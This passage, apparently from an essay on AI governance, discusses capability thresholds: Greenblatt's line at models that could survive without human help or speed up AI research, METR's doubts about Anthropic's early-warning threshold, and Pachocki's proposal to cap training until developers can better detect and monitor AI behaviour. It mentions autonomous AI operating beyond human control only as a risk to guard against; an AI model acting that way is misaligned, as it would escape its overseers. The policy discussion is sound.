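These frameworks apply mainly to closed models. For open weights, Greenblatt would set the threshold at models that could survive without human help or significantly speed up AI research. A fixed threshold is easier for outsiders to enforce than a general judgement about risk, but developers first have to know whether a model crosses it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggest that even people with extensive access may not be sure.

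Pachocki has proposed tying the line to a developer's ability to detect problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea: companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would stay below a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In the simple model, developers would have to shorten detection time before they allowed the rate or severity of losses to rise.

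Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss record in response, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.
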